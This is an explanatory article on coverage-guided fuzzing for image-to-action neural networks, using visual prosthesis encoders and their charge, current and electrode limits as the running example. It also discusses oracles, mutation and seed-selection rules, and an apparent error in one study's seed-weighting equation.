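# Coverage-guided fuzzing for finding safety violations in image-to-action systems

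## Fuzzing and the systems that turn images into actions

Coverage-guided fuzzing tests software automatically. A program called a fuzzer takes a few ordinary inputs, alters them at random, runs the software on each altered copy, and keeps the copies that make the software do something new, to alter further. Programmers have used it for more than a decade to find inputs that crash ordinary programs. Since 2018 researchers have adapted it to neural networks, including networks whose outputs steer a vehicle or stimulate a nerve. In these networks, the failures worth finding are outputs that break a safety limit, such as too much electric charge through one electrode. A fuzzer built for ordinary programs would miss nearly all of them.

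In an image-to-action pipeline, a learned model receives an image and returns numbers that control a physical device. We can write this as y = M(x), where x is the image (a long list of pixel values), M is the trained model and y is a list of continuous numbers. An image classifier, by contrast, picks a label from a fixed set.

Driving models are the most familiar image-to-action systems. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) examined one that sets a steering value and a speed for every camera frame; a steering value of 0.02 meant almost straight ahead, and 0.5 meant a right turn. *VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested robot-arm models that take a camera image and a written instruction and return seven numbers: three move the gripper through space, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. In a visual prosthesis, an implant meant to restore some sight to blind people, the model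 turns a camera image into electrical settings for an array of electrodes.

With the car and the arm, each action changes what the camera sees next, so a bad output may matter only because of what follows it, or may not matter at all if the model recovers. A model like this, which chooses an action at every time step, is called a policy. Fuzzing is easier to explain with a prosthesis model, which can be tested one image at a time, so I use that as the running example from here on.

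### Fuzzing ordinary programs

Fuzzing began in 1988, when Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was connected to the office computer over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. Noise on the line inserted stray characters into his commands. This was normal at the time, but Miller was surprised that the characters crashed standard programs, including text editors.

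For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) wrote fuzz, a program that generates random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. On the six versions they tested broadly, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung.

They never checked whether a program's output was right. In testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a run has passed or failed, and the oracle here was very crude. A program failed if it crashed or stopped responding, and otherwise it passed. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter by Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, gives the example of a Java compiler that prints the Gettysburg Address in Latin, which would pass as long as it did not crash. The advantage of this oracle is that nobody has to write down what correct output looks like,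 so a machine can check any number of tests.

Purely random input has a weakness of its own. Most programs check the format of their input first, and random characters rarely get past that check, so the logic behind it goes untested. Coverage-guided fuzzers get around this by building on partial successes. The best known is AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), which Michal Zalewski wrote at Google and released in November 2013; AFL++ is its maintained successor. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026) describes its operation, which comes down to a loop:

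1. Pick a seed. The user supplies one or more sample input files, and AFL holds them in a queue.
2. Mutate it. AFL flips some bits, adds a small number to a byte, overwrites a value with one that often causes trouble (0, or the largest possible integer), or splices two files together.
3. Run the program on the mutated file. A special compiler has already inserted small recording instructions into the program, and these log which parts of the code the run passes through.
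4. If the program crashed or hung in a way that AFL has not seen before, save the input for a human to look at.
5. If the run reached new code, add the mutated file to the queue as a seed. If it did not, throw the file away. Return to step 1.

"New code" has an exact meaning in step 5. A program consists of blocks of instructions joined by branches, and AFL records each jump from one block to the next. Suppose that one run passes through blocks A, B, C, D and E in that order. A second run that goes A, B, C, A, E contains two jumps absent from the first, C to A and A to E, so AFL keeps its input. A third run might loop through A, B and C several times before finishing with D and E. It takes a different route overall, but every single jump in it has already occurred, and by this criterion it adds nothing. (AFL also keeps rough counts of how often each jump occurs, so a large change in the number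 of loops can still register.)

Most of coverage-guided fuzzing's effectiveness comes from the keeping rule. AFL++'s *Technical Details* compares AFL with blind fuzzing, which mutates inputs without any feedback. Both started from a meaningless text file and fuzzed GNU patch, a program that reads a list of edits in a strict format and applies them to other files. Blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code, and AFL reached 1,765. The blind run produced only the first four bytes of a valid edit list, whereas AFL built a list with four complete sections by keeping useful random changes one at a time. The nearly eightfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though the comparison covers only one program and the figures come from the tool's own documentation.

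### What breaks when the program is a neural network

None of this transfers directly to a model such as M. The trouble starts with the feedback in step 5.

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of learned weights and then applies a simple function to each result. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) point out in *TensorFuzz* that the code for this may contain many branches, but they mostly depend on the size of the matrices, which is the same for every image. Two unrelated photographs therefore run through the same instructions in the same order, and only the numbers differ. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that, for most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the network's neurons.

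With such a target, the first image fills in AFL's whole map of jumps. Every later image follows the same route, so AFL finds nothing new and discards it, and the queue never grows beyond the seeds that the user supplied. AFL keeps running, but as a blind fuzzer. The effect of losing guidance is less clear than it was for GNU patch, since an image model has no strict file format for the fuzzer to discover piece by piece. Only experiments can settle whether guidance helps here.

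Image-to-action systems can also fail without crashing. Pei and colleagues give an example from a network built on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design for self-driving cars. The network correctly output a left turn for a picture of a bend in the road, but output a right turn, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy of the same picture. The program ran normally and returned a valid number both times, so Miller's oracle would have passed both runs.

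An implant can hide the failure even more thoroughly. Downing, Peng and colleagues (2026) note in *Fuzzing the brain*, the source of the running example, that the device's firmware typically clips, rescales or drops an unsafe stimulus before it reaches the patient. This protects the patient at that moment, but it also keeps anyone watching the device from learning that the model produced an unsafe stimulus.

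So the tester has to define what counts as a failure. Odena and Goodfellow let the user supply a function that flags the unwanted state. In one experiment it flagged outputs that were not numbers, which are roughly a network's equivalent of a crash. Pang and colleagues, who tested models that act over time, counted dangerous events such as collisions as failures. For the prosthesis, Downing and colleagues wrote each safety limit as an inequality that y must satisfy, and a test is a violation if its output breaks any of these inequalities.

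Limits on the output have a practical advantage: a tester can check a current against a maximum without knowing what the right current would have been, whereas testing a classifier on an altered photograph requires knowing the right label. The check is almost as easy as watching for a crash, but neither shows whether the output is correct. A prosthesis model that returned the same faint, harmless pattern for every image would never violate a limit, yet it would be useless.

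Fuzzing a network also requires different mutations. *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) observes that the bit flips and block swaps of a fuzzer like AFL mostly produce inputs that mean nothing to a network's users. A bit flipped in a compressed image file may only test the software that unpacks the file. Fuzzers for networks therefore change the picture itself by shifting, rotating or blurring it, changing its brightness, or adding noise. They keep the image size and range of pixel values that the model requires.

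That leaves the coverage signal. The fuzzer needs some other number that rises when the model does something it has not done before. Researchers have computed it from activity inside the network (neuron coverage) and from the values that the model returns (output coverage), and the choice between them is the most disputed part of the method. The rule for using the number is the same in either case. Write Cov(T) for the coverage, between 0 and 1, that a set of tests T has reached, and S for the current pool of seeds. The fuzzer adds a new image x′ to the pool only if

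Cov(S ∪ {x′}) > Cov(S).

With those replacements, the old loop works again. In the version that Downing and colleagues built, the fuzzer picks a seed image, makes ten randomly altered copies, and runs the model on each. If a copy's output breaks a limit, the fuzzer adds that copy to the list of violations. Separately, if the copy raises coverage, the fuzzer adds it to the pool. An image with a safe output can therefore join the pool, while a near-copy of a known violation may be listed without joining it. The campaign ends when it has used up its budget of tests.

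### How a visual prosthesis turns a picture into current

A visual prosthesis bypasses damaged parts of the visual system by stimulating the parts that come after them. Surgeons implant an array of small electrodes either on the retina at the back of the eye or in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. When an electrode delivers current, the user sees a spot of light, called a phosphene. The device has to build a recognisable scene from these spots.

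Each electrode delivers a train of short pulses. Each pulse sends current one way and then the other, so that the charge balances. Three settings describe the train: its frequency (pulses per second), pulse duration and amplitude (the strength of the current). Downing and colleagues write these as fᵢ, pᵢ and aᵢ for electrode i, and the full output y lists the settings for every electrode in the array.

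In the retinal model that Downing and colleagues used, each phosphene is a blurred ellipse whose brightness and size depend on the pulse's amplitude and frequency. The ellipse stretches along the nerve fibres beneath the electrode, so the same pulse can look different at two places on the same retina. The pulse also looks different from one user to another, so the model has parameters fitted to each user.

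Much research has gone into forward models, which are programs that predict what a user will see from a given stimulus. The device has to do the reverse and find the stimulus that would make the user see a given picture. Granley, Relic and Beyeler (2022), in *Hybrid Neural Autoencoders for Stimulus Encoding in Visual and Other Sensory Neuroprostheses*, treated this as an inverse problem and trained a neural network M to solve it. M takes an image x and returns a stimulus M(x), which the forward model F turns into a predicted percept, F(M(x)). Training adjusts the weights of M to bring this percept closer to the picture the user ought to see, while F stays fixed. The trained network M is the encoder.

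This way of training is also a reason to expect violations. The objective rewards accuracy in the predicted percept. Unless the designers add a term for safety, it does not penalise a large current or a pulse too long to fit between its neighbours, so training will favour an extreme setting that makes the percept even slightly more accurate. Downing and colleagues chose encoders trained without explicit safety constraints.

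They tested two types. The retinal encoder drives a 15 × 15 array of electrodes, spaced 400 micrometres apart, and chooses all three settings for each, which gives 225 × 3 = 675 outputs per image. Even if each output could take only ten values, there would be 10⁶⁷⁵ possible patterns. No campaign can come close to trying them all, so any measure of coverage has to summarise them.

The cortical encoder is smaller. It uses 60 electrodes of a 96-channel Utah array, a grid implanted in the primary visual cortex. It sets only their amplitudes and keeps frequency and pulse duration constant. With 60 outputs, the fuzzer has less to explore, but limits on the whole array, such as the total current and the number of electrodes active at once, matter more. All the tests ran on computers with simulated users, but encoders of this general kind have reached early clinical evaluation.

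### The line of work from 2017 to 2026

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 papers and traced the earliest research to 2017, when DeepXplore introduced neuron coverage. Because DeepXplore used the network's gradients to choose how to change an image, rather than changing it at random, it was not yet a fuzzer in the strict sense.

TensorFuzz applied the AFL-style loop to neural networks in July 2018. DeepHunter, a 2018 preprint that later work cites as a 2019 publication, added the image transformations that the prosthesis study later borrowed. Both treated a test as a single input with a single output. MDPFuzz, presented in July 2022, extended fuzzing to policies by altering the starting situation and then letting the model act.

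VLATest, published in July 2025, applied fuzzing to robot arms that follow written instructions. It is only loosely related to coverage-guided fuzzing because it generates each scene from scratch at random, without a coverage signal. Downing and colleagues posted the prosthesis study as a preprint in December 2025, and the *Journal of Neural Engineering* published it in March 2026. The study returned to the full coverage-guided loop and measured coverage of the stimulation settings themselves.

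## Turning safety limits into automatic checks

Most safety requirements do not arrive in a form that a computer can check. "The implant must not injure the retina" is a sensible thing to ask of an encoder, but an encoder returns pulse settings, and injury is not among them. The tester has to find a quantity α(y) that a program can calculate from the output y and that rises with the danger, and then pick a maximum c for it. The check is

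V(y) = α(y) − c ≤ 0.

Choosing α and c is harder than doing the arithmetic, which is trivial. A bad choice can go unnoticed because the check still returns a result.

### Four limits for an implant

Downing and colleagues wrote four checks of this form. Two of them apply to every electrode separately:

- The pulse has to fit its period. An electrode that delivers f pulses per second has 1000/f milliseconds for each one. The two halves of the pulse, called phases, each last p milliseconds. So V_PI = 2p − 1000/f, where PI stands for "physically impossible".
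- The charge has to stay within a maximum, ε₁. Charge is current multiplied by time, so a phase of length p and amplitude a carries p·a, and V_CD = p·a − ε₁.

The other two apply to the array as a whole:

- The total current has to stay within ε₂, so V_IC = Σaᵢ − ε₂. Too much current at once can destabilise the hardware or spread into tissue that nobody meant to stimulate.
- The number of active electrodes has to stay within ε₃, so V_AE = (number of electrodes with aᵢ > 0) − ε₃. This holds down power use and crosstalk, which is interference between electrodes.

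The thresholds differ between the two encoders:

| Limit | Applies to | Retinal encoder | Cortical encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse fits its period | each electrode | 2p ≤ 1000/f | always met |
| Charge per phase (ε₁) | each electrode | 0.628 µC | 20.4 nC (0.0204 µC) |
| Total current (ε₂) | whole array | 6 mA | 3.6 mA |
| Active electrodes (ε₃) | whole array | 100 of 225 | 30 of 60 |

The cortical encoder varies only the amplitudes, so its pulses always fit and its charge limit is effectively a cap on amplitude. The retinal encoder needs 452 comparisons per image, two for each of the 225 electrodes and two for the array.

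A retinal electrode set to 300 Hz, with 2 ms phases at 400 µA, would break two limits. The two phases need 4 ms, but at 300 Hz a new pulse starts every 3.33 ms, so the device cannot deliver the pulse as specified. Each phase also carries 2 ms × 400 µA = 800 nC, or 0.8 µC, which exceeds the charge limit of 0.628 µC. Correcting one violation does not correct the other, because lowering the frequency to 250 Hz would make the pulse just fit but leave the charge at 0.8 µC, while lowering the current to 314 µA would make the charge acceptable but leave the pulse too long.

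The two excesses are hard to compare because one is in milliseconds and the other in microcoulombs. Dividing each quantity by its limit, instead of subtracting the limit, gives the violation proportion. Here it is 4/3.33 = 1.2 for the timing and 0.8/0.628 = 1.27 for the charge, so the charge exceeds its limit by a slightly larger proportion.

Another example sets 90 electrodes to 70 µA each, with phases of 0.45 ms at 20 Hz. Each phase carries 0.0315 µC, about 5% of the limit. The pulses fit easily within the 50 ms period, and the number of electrodes is below the limit of 100. But the currents add up to 6.3 mA, which is over the limit of 6 mA. Checking the electrodes one at a time would miss this violation. A check on the array alone would have passed the 400 µA electrode in the first example, because it uses less than 7% of the total current allowance.

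These formulas simplify the device, so they can raise false alarms or miss real violations. V_IC adds up the amplitudes as if every electrode fired at the same instant, but a device can stagger its electrodes in time. *Stress-Based Assessment of Bio-Inspired Phosphene Vision Encoding* (2026) describes work by Kasowski and colleagues in which a checkerboard firing order reduced the risk of overstimulation without harming object recognition. If a device fired the 90 electrodes in two equal groups, no more than 3.15 mA would flow at once, and the violation would be a false alarm. V_PI can miss violations because it allows no time between the two phases of a pulse. In *Factors affecting two-point discrimination in Argus II patients*, Yücel, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) tested people with retinal implants using pulses that had a gap between the phases. A pulse that only just passes the check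 would not fit once the device added that gap.

### Where the charge limits come from

Of the four limits, the charge limit has the longest scientific history and relates most directly to injury. During each phase of a pulse, voltage builds up where the metal meets the tissue. Above a certain voltage, chemical reactions begin that the opposite phase cannot reverse. According to *Electrochemical and electrophysiological considerations for clinical high channel count neural interfaces*, the first of these is typically the splitting of water. Researchers also suspect that platinum dissolving from the electrode poisons nearby cells, and that overstimulating many neurons can itself injure them.

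In 1990 McCreery and colleagues published animal experiments on how charge per phase and charge density (charge divided by the electrode's surface area) jointly affect neural injury. Shannon used largely these data, according to *Safety of long-term electrical peripheral nerve stimulation*, to draw a boundary between safe and harmful stimulation in 1992:

log₁₀ D = k − log₁₀ Q,

where Q is the charge per phase in microcoulombs, D is the charge density in microcoulombs per square centimetre, and k is a constant between 1.5 and 2.0. Since D = Q/A for an electrode of area A, the largest allowed charge is Q = √(A × 10ᵏ). A larger electrode may therefore deliver more charge, but only in proportion to the square root of its area.

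The equation has become a standard reference, but Li, Frederick and colleagues (2024) note in *NeurostimML* that Shannon offered it only as "an initial framework for designing future animal safety studies". The data came from electrodes of 0.01 to 0.5 cm² lying over the cortex of cats.

Li and colleagues then tested how well the equation predicts injury. They collected 385 combinations of stimulation settings from 58 studies, and about half of the combinations had damaged tissue. With the best value of k, the equation classified 63.9% of them correctly, when guessing would get about half. At the commonly used k = 1.85, it mostly erred in the more dangerous direction, classing roughly two thirds of the damaging settings as harmless but fewer than a tenth of the harmless ones as damaging. Experimenters may well favour settings near the suspected boundary, where prediction is hardest, so the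 equation could do better on ordinary stimulation. Even so, these results only weakly support using it as a safety limit.

The equation can also be too strict. *Non-clinical and Pre-clinical Testing to Demonstrate Safety of the Barostim Neo Electrode* describes an electrode with a coating that lets it pass more charge before it starts to dissolve. For an uncoated disc of the same 1 mm diameter, the equation sets the limit at about 90 µC/cm². Stimulation at up to 255 µC/cm² in living tissue caused no damage.

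Downing and colleagues took the retinal threshold of 0.628 µC from a surgeon manual rather than directly from Shannon's equation. The manual is for the Argus II, a 60-electrode retinal implant that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2013. The researchers describe the manual's figure as the FDA's limit on charge density applied to the size of the device's electrodes.

That derivation is hard to reproduce. *Axonal stimulation affects the linear summation of single-point perception* (Hou, Nanduri and colleagues, 2024) gives the diameter of an Argus II electrode as 200 µm, which makes its area 0.000314 cm². On that area, the fuzzing study's threshold of 0.628 µC is 2 mC/cm². Yücel and colleagues, who stimulated people through the same device, stayed below 1 mC/cm² per phase, which corresponds to 0.314 µC, half the fuzzing study's threshold. They give the diameter as 225 µm,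 which would narrow the gap but not close it. The factor of two may come from counting both phases of the pulse, but this is a guess, because Downing and colleagues do not state the density or the area behind their number. If the lower figure is right, the retinal check wrongly passes every stimulus between 0.314 and 0.628 µC. Downing and colleagues repeated their comparison of fuzzing strategies with each threshold lowered by 10%, a much smaller change than a factor of two.

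Shannon's equation would be stricter still. For a disc 200 µm across, it allows between 0.10 and 0.18 µC, depending on k, though this extrapolates to an electrode about thirty times smaller than any in the original data. Experiments on the retina also suggest lower limits. *Chronic Electrical Stimulation with a Suprachoroidal Retinal Prosthesis* reports earlier findings that retinal cells in a dish became less responsive above 133 µC/cm², and that damage appeared in living eyes above about 250 µC/cm². Those studies used different electrodes, so the figures do not apply directly, but 2 mC/cm² is eight times the 250 µC/cm² figure.

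Some evidence points the other way. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit* for the Argus II reports that no retinal damage from excessive stimulation occurred in the clinical trial. In a laboratory test, electrode arrays ran at the maximum charge density for the equivalent of 32 years without a significant change in their electrical behaviour. But the trial participants may rarely have received stimulation near the maximum, and the laboratory test was done in salt water, so it did not measure effects on the retina.

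The cortical threshold has a more direct basis because Downing and colleagues matched it to published studies of people with Utah arrays. They regard it as conservative. Li and colleagues mention a boundary of 4 nC per phase, a fifth of the cortical threshold, but it applies only to electrodes smaller than 2,000 µm². Whether the two figures conflict depends on how much metal is exposed at the tip of each electrode.

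Downing and colleagues drew on published work, FDA specifications and advice from clinical experts to set the array-wide limits. The retinal limit of 100 active electrodes must involve some judgement about how an array larger than the Argus II would behave, because that device has only 60 electrodes.

The checks are still useful. A tester who saves every output can compare it with a new threshold later without rerunning the encoder, and an electrode at three times its charge limit is worth investigating even if the limit is off by a factor of two. But the number of violations depends on the thresholds used, and an output that passes has only been shown to be below a limit that may be too high.

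### What the four limits leave out

The charge limit applies to a single phase of a single pulse. An electrode that delivers 0.6 µC per phase passes at both 20 Hz and 250 Hz, although it delivers more than twelve times as much charge per second at the higher rate. When Li and colleagues ranked the features that best predicted tissue damage, the charge accumulated over a day came second, after the shape of the pulse. The fuzzer would record no violations for an encoder that stayed just under every limit on every image for sixteen hours a day.

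Pulse length also affects safety apart from its effect on total charge. The safe current falls as pulses get longer, but not proportionally, because a longer pulse gives the chemical reactions more time. V_CD, however, treats a short, strong pulse and a long, weak one as equally risky if p·a is the same.

The four limits do not cover heat, electrode wear or the slow response of tissue. Engineers can test some of these on the device itself. For the Argus II, an experiment in dogs confirmed that the implant's surface stayed within 2 °C of normal body temperature. Tissue response is harder to test, and an unknown effect cannot be written as an inequality. The FDA warned in its summary that the long-term effects of stimulation were unknown and might include deterioration of the retina or optic nerve. Downing and colleagues propose testing with real hardware next, so that the checks can include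 heat, electrode impedance and tissue response.

A tester could also replace the simple charge formula with a better predictor of injury. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on 13 features, including pulse shape and hours of stimulation per day, and it classified 88.3% of held-out cases correctly. But its data excluded retinal studies, and the held-out set contained only 77 cases. The classifier would also be less transparent than the formula, which anyone can check by confirming that 0.8 is more than 0.628. A disputed classification would need a separate investigation.

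### When there is no limit to compare with

For many image-to-action systems, nobody could write a list of output limits that covers the important failures, even imperfectly. A steering value of 0.5 is correct at a right turn but can steer a car into a wall beside a straight road. A robot arm can stay under its maximum gripper speed, which is easy to check, and still pick up the wrong object.

One alternative is to compare the model with itself. A tester may not know the correct steering value for a photograph, but can still insist that a slightly darker copy should produce nearly the same one. This is a metamorphic check, and for an image x and its altered copy x′ it takes the form

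|M(x) − M(x′)| ≤ δ.

The driving network that Pei and colleagues found steering into the guardrail would fail this check. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) presents Nomos, a language for writing such rules, and a testing framework that searches for inputs that break them. The framework found violations in image classifiers and speech recognisers, among other models.

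Somebody still has to choose the tolerance δ, usually with less evidence than there is for a charge threshold. The check also passes a model that is consistently wrong, such as a network that steers into the guardrail in both pictures. Metamorphic checks therefore work best for finding unstable behaviour. They also need at least two runs of the model for each test.

A crash is easy to detect but may not be the policy's fault, since surrounding traffic can make a collision unavoidable. Enişer therefore counts a failure as a bug only if the best possible policy could have avoided it from the same starting state. Because nobody has that policy, Enişer's tool, π-fuzz, compares related states instead. Suppose a policy crosses rough ground safely but falls on the same ground after the tester removes an obstacle. The second situation is easier, so the fall was avoidable. This comparison can identify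 a bug without anyone working out the correct actions, but it misses any bug that makes the policy fail in both situations. Other researchers run a second policy from the same starting state to see whether it survives.

Benchmarks for robot arms typically judge whether the robot did what the instruction asked with a hand-written check on the final state of the simulation, such as whether the bowl is in the cabinet and the door is closed. Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026) report in *MANGO* that in many of the runs that passed such checks, the robot dropped the object beside the cabinet door and then happened to push it inside when closing the door. MANGO uses language models to split an instruction into steps and write a simulator check for each. For example, "Store the bottle of water in the fridge" becomes open, pick, place and close. These checks found about as many failures as the hand-written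 ones, and also showed which step had gone wrong.

Another approach is to show a video of the run to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and ask whether the robot succeeded. Saurabh, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, tried this on 1,032 simulated videos, half of them successes and half failures, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash as judges. Their results work out to roughly these error rates:

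| Task | GPT-4.1: failures passed | GPT-4.1: successes rejected | Gemini-2.5-Flash: failures passed | Gemini-2.5-Flash: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 5% | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| Pick up | 16% | 46% | 54% | 16% |
| Put in | 2% | 26% | 18% | 35% |
| Put on | 3% | 25% | 42% | 13% |

For safety testing, the worse mistake is to pass a failure, and Gemini passed more than half of the failures on two of the four tasks. In one case, the arm put a Coca-Cola can in the basket when the instruction was to put in a Pepsi can. A tester could not use the models' confidence to filter out the mistakes, because it was almost always very high for both judges and only weakly related to whether they were right. Newer models have since replaced both and may well judge more accurately.

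GPT-4.1 missed few failures, but its false alarms would become a burden as robots improve. The robot models in these videos failed about three quarters of their attempts to pick something up, so at present most alarms would be real. If a better robot failed only once in 100 runs, a campaign of 10,000 runs on "put in", GPT-4.1's best task, would produce about 98 correctly flagged failures and 2,600 false alarms, and a person would have to sort through them all. Each judgement also took about seven seconds and cost about three cents, so judging the whole campaign one video at a time would take about 19 hours and cost about $300. The 452 comparisons for a retinal stimulus take almost no time or money.

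## Choosing and altering the test images

Because these checks take so little computation, a campaign's findings depend mostly on the images the fuzzer feeds to the encoder. Downing and colleagues ran each fuzzing strategy from six different sets of starting images. Three sets came from the encoder's own training data and three from ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The ImageNet pictures show real scenes that differ from those in the training data, so they test the encoder on unfamiliar images even before the fuzzer alters them.

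### Making a mutant

The fuzzer then alters these images. Most of the alterations have a rough equivalent in what happens to a camera that someone wears on their head:

| Alteration | Effect on the picture | When a camera might do something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | moves sideways, up or down | the wearer turns slightly |
| Rotation | turns about its centre | the wearer tilts their head |
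| Scaling | grows or shrinks | the wearer steps closer or further away |
| Shear | leans, so that a square becomes a slanted box | a camera that records row by row pans quickly |
| Brightness or contrast | becomes lighter, darker, flatter or harsher | the lighting or exposure changes |
| Blur | loses fine detail | the camera moves or loses focus |
| Noise | gains random grain | the scene is dim |
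| Pixel changes | a few pixels take other values | the sensor has faulty pixels |

All the transformations except the pixel changes, which Downing and colleagues added, come from DeepHunter. Xie and colleagues divided them there into affine transformations, which move pixels (shift, rotation, scaling and shear), and pixel-value transformations, which change pixels' values without moving them.

The prosthesis fuzzer makes ten mutants from a seed, each time applying one randomly chosen alteration to the seed itself rather than to the previous mutant. Downing and colleagues chose ten to explore each seed reasonably well without filling the pool with versions of one picture early in the campaign.

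The fuzzer updates the coverage each time a mutant joins the pool, so if the third and fourth mutants produce the same new behaviour, the fuzzer adds only the third. Two of the comparison strategies in the study don't use the coverage test. One never adds a mutant to the pool, and the other adds every mutant.

In DeepHunter, Xie and colleagues record a failed test and keep it out of the pool, whereas the prosthesis fuzzer lets a violating image become a seed if it also raises coverage. There is little reason to keep altering a picture that a classifier already gets wrong. A charge limit, however, can be exceeded by 1% or by 50%, so altering a mild violation further may lead to a severe one. Reusing violating images also increases the risk of collecting many versions of the same violation.

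Once a mutant becomes a seed, alterations accumulate. A picture rotated by 15 degrees can produce one rotated by 30, which can produce one that is also blurred and half as bright. One of DeepHunter's results shows that a fuzzer can depend heavily on this accumulation. In a 24-hour campaign on the image classifier ResNet-20, the simplest form of neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches of images, so the pool stopped growing. Every later test was a single alteration away from an image already in the pool, and the campaign found no errors. Xie and colleagues attribute this to their cautious settings, under which one alteration rarely caused an error. With five other coverage measures, the same network produced between 6,100 and 7,900 distinct failing tests.

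Accumulated changes can also ruin an image. Xie and colleagues therefore allow at most one affine transformation in a mutant's ancestry, while pixel-value transformations can repeat within limits. *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, a short paper on the tool by Xie, Chen and colleagues, explains that in their experience, repeated affine changes tended to produce invalid images. Downing and colleagues describe their procedure only as similar to DeepHunter's. They do not specify whether the prosthesis fuzzer keeps the one-affine rule or how much a single alteration can change an image.

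### Picking the next seed

As the pool grows, the fuzzer has to decide which seed to alter next. DeepHunter favours the ones it has used least. If g(s) is the number of times that the fuzzer has already picked seed s, the rule is

P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ if g(s) < (1 − p_min) × γ, and P(s) = p_min otherwise.

The constant γ sets how quickly a seed loses priority, and p_min is a floor that ensures old seeds can still be chosen. The original rule scores batches of images, but it works the same way for single images. P must be either a relative weight or the probability that the fuzzer accepts a seed once it has considered it. It can't be the probability of picking that seed in a single draw, because two unused seeds both have P = 1.

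The prosthesis study adapts this rule, but the version in its equation 6 is different:

P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ if g(s) > 1 − p_min × γ, and P(s) = p_min otherwise.

The inequality points the other way and a pair of brackets has gone. Suppose γ is 20 and p_min is 0.1. The original rule switches to the floor at 18 picks. In the altered rule the threshold is 1 − 2 = −1, every seed is above it, and the floor never applies:

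| Times picked | DeepHunter's rule | Equation 6 as published |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

A negative probability is meaningless. The formula also fails for new seeds when γ is smaller. At γ = 5 the threshold is 0.5, so an unused seed gets a probability of 0.1 while a seed picked once gets 0.8, even though the rule is meant to favor seeds that have been used less.

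The equation also conflicts with the text around it. Downing and colleagues write that they weight a seed by how often it has led to new violations, yet they define g(s) as the number of times the seed has already been selected. These are opposite policies, since the first favors seeds that have led to violations and the second favors seeds that have been selected less often. The preprint contains the same formula and description, so the journal's typesetters did not introduce the problem.

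The most likely explanation is an error in copying DeepHunter's rule, because the article credits the equation to DeepHunter and says that p_min exists to stop any seed from being permanently ignored. The code that Downing and colleagues published with the article would show which rule produced their results. If the program followed the printed formula and treated negative values as zero, it would have stopped using each seed after γ picks.

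An experiment with the DeepHunter tool suggests that the exact weighting of seeds matters less than not favouring the newest ones. Xie and colleagues fuzzed LeNet-4, a small network that reads handwritten digits, for 2,000 iterations under several selection rules. The rule that favours little-used seeds found 2,096 errors, and picking seeds uniformly at random found 2,030, a difference of about 3%. Two rules that favour the newest seeds, taken from the earlier tools TensorFuzz and DeepTest, found 680 and 677. The 3% difference could easily be noise in a comparison on one small network, but the threefold gap is much harder to explain that way.

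TensorFuzz's rule shows why favouring new seeds can work so badly. At each step it picks one of six seeds, made up of the five newest and one drawn at random from the whole pool. Five picks in six therefore go to the newest seeds, which are often variations on one picture.

In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) measured the effect on much larger pools. They gave the fuzzer every test image that the network classified correctly, between 7,400 and 24,166 images depending on the dataset, and ran 15,000 iterations. With TensorFuzz's rule, an average of 6.99% of the starting images over four datasets had at least one descendant that the network misclassified, compared with 64.61% with DeepHunter's.

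Vekariya and colleagues also tried their own rule, equalised sampling, which reached 77.58%. It keeps a count for each starting image and skips any image whose count has passed a maximum, normally 100. DeepHunter's rule counts each mutant separately, so an image whose mutants keep raising coverage can keep supplying new seeds, each with full priority. Equalised sampling limits this by applying one maximum to a starting image and all its mutants together. Varying the maximum from 50 to 250 changed the share of images that led to a failure by only about one percentage point.

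The gap in the average nearly disappears on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where equalised sampling reached 48.82% and DeepHunter's rule 48.10%. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many of these images never trigger new coverage under any rule. The limit on iterations may be a simpler explanation. If each iteration picks one seed, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of SVHN's 24,166 images, even if the fuzzer never picks the same image twice. On the same assumption, TensorFuzz's random slot gets about 2,500 picks, enough for roughly a tenth of the images, and the measured share was under 4.1%.

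All four subjects were image classifiers, and misclassifying a digit is a different kind of failure from overcharging an electrode. The measure also shows how widely failures were spread over the starting images rather than how many there were, so a fuzzer could score well by finding one trivial failure for each image. Spread is still of some value for a prosthesis, because a designer learns more from violations that begin with a street, a face and a kitchen than from a thousand that begin with the same kitchen. Equalised sampling would be easy to add to the prosthesis fuzzer, since it needs only a counter for each starting image.

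### Running tests together

A fuzzer is also more likely to find a violation if it runs more tests. Graphics processors can apply the same arithmetic to many inputs at once, so running 100 images through a network together may take little longer than running one. DeepHunter grouped its images for this reason. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) extends the idea to the entire loop, so that seed selection, alteration, checking and the coverage update all operate on the whole batch.

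Each image in the batch has its own permitted region and output check. The region sets a lower and an upper bound for every pixel, written l ≤ x ≤ u. After each alteration, the fuzzer moves any pixel outside its bounds back to the nearest permitted value. A pixel that starts at 120 with a permitted change of 10 therefore stays between 110 and 130, however many times the fuzzer alters it. Zhang and Sui build the bounds and the output check into the network as extra layers with no trainable parameters, so one pass through this network confines, runs and checks every altered image in the batch.

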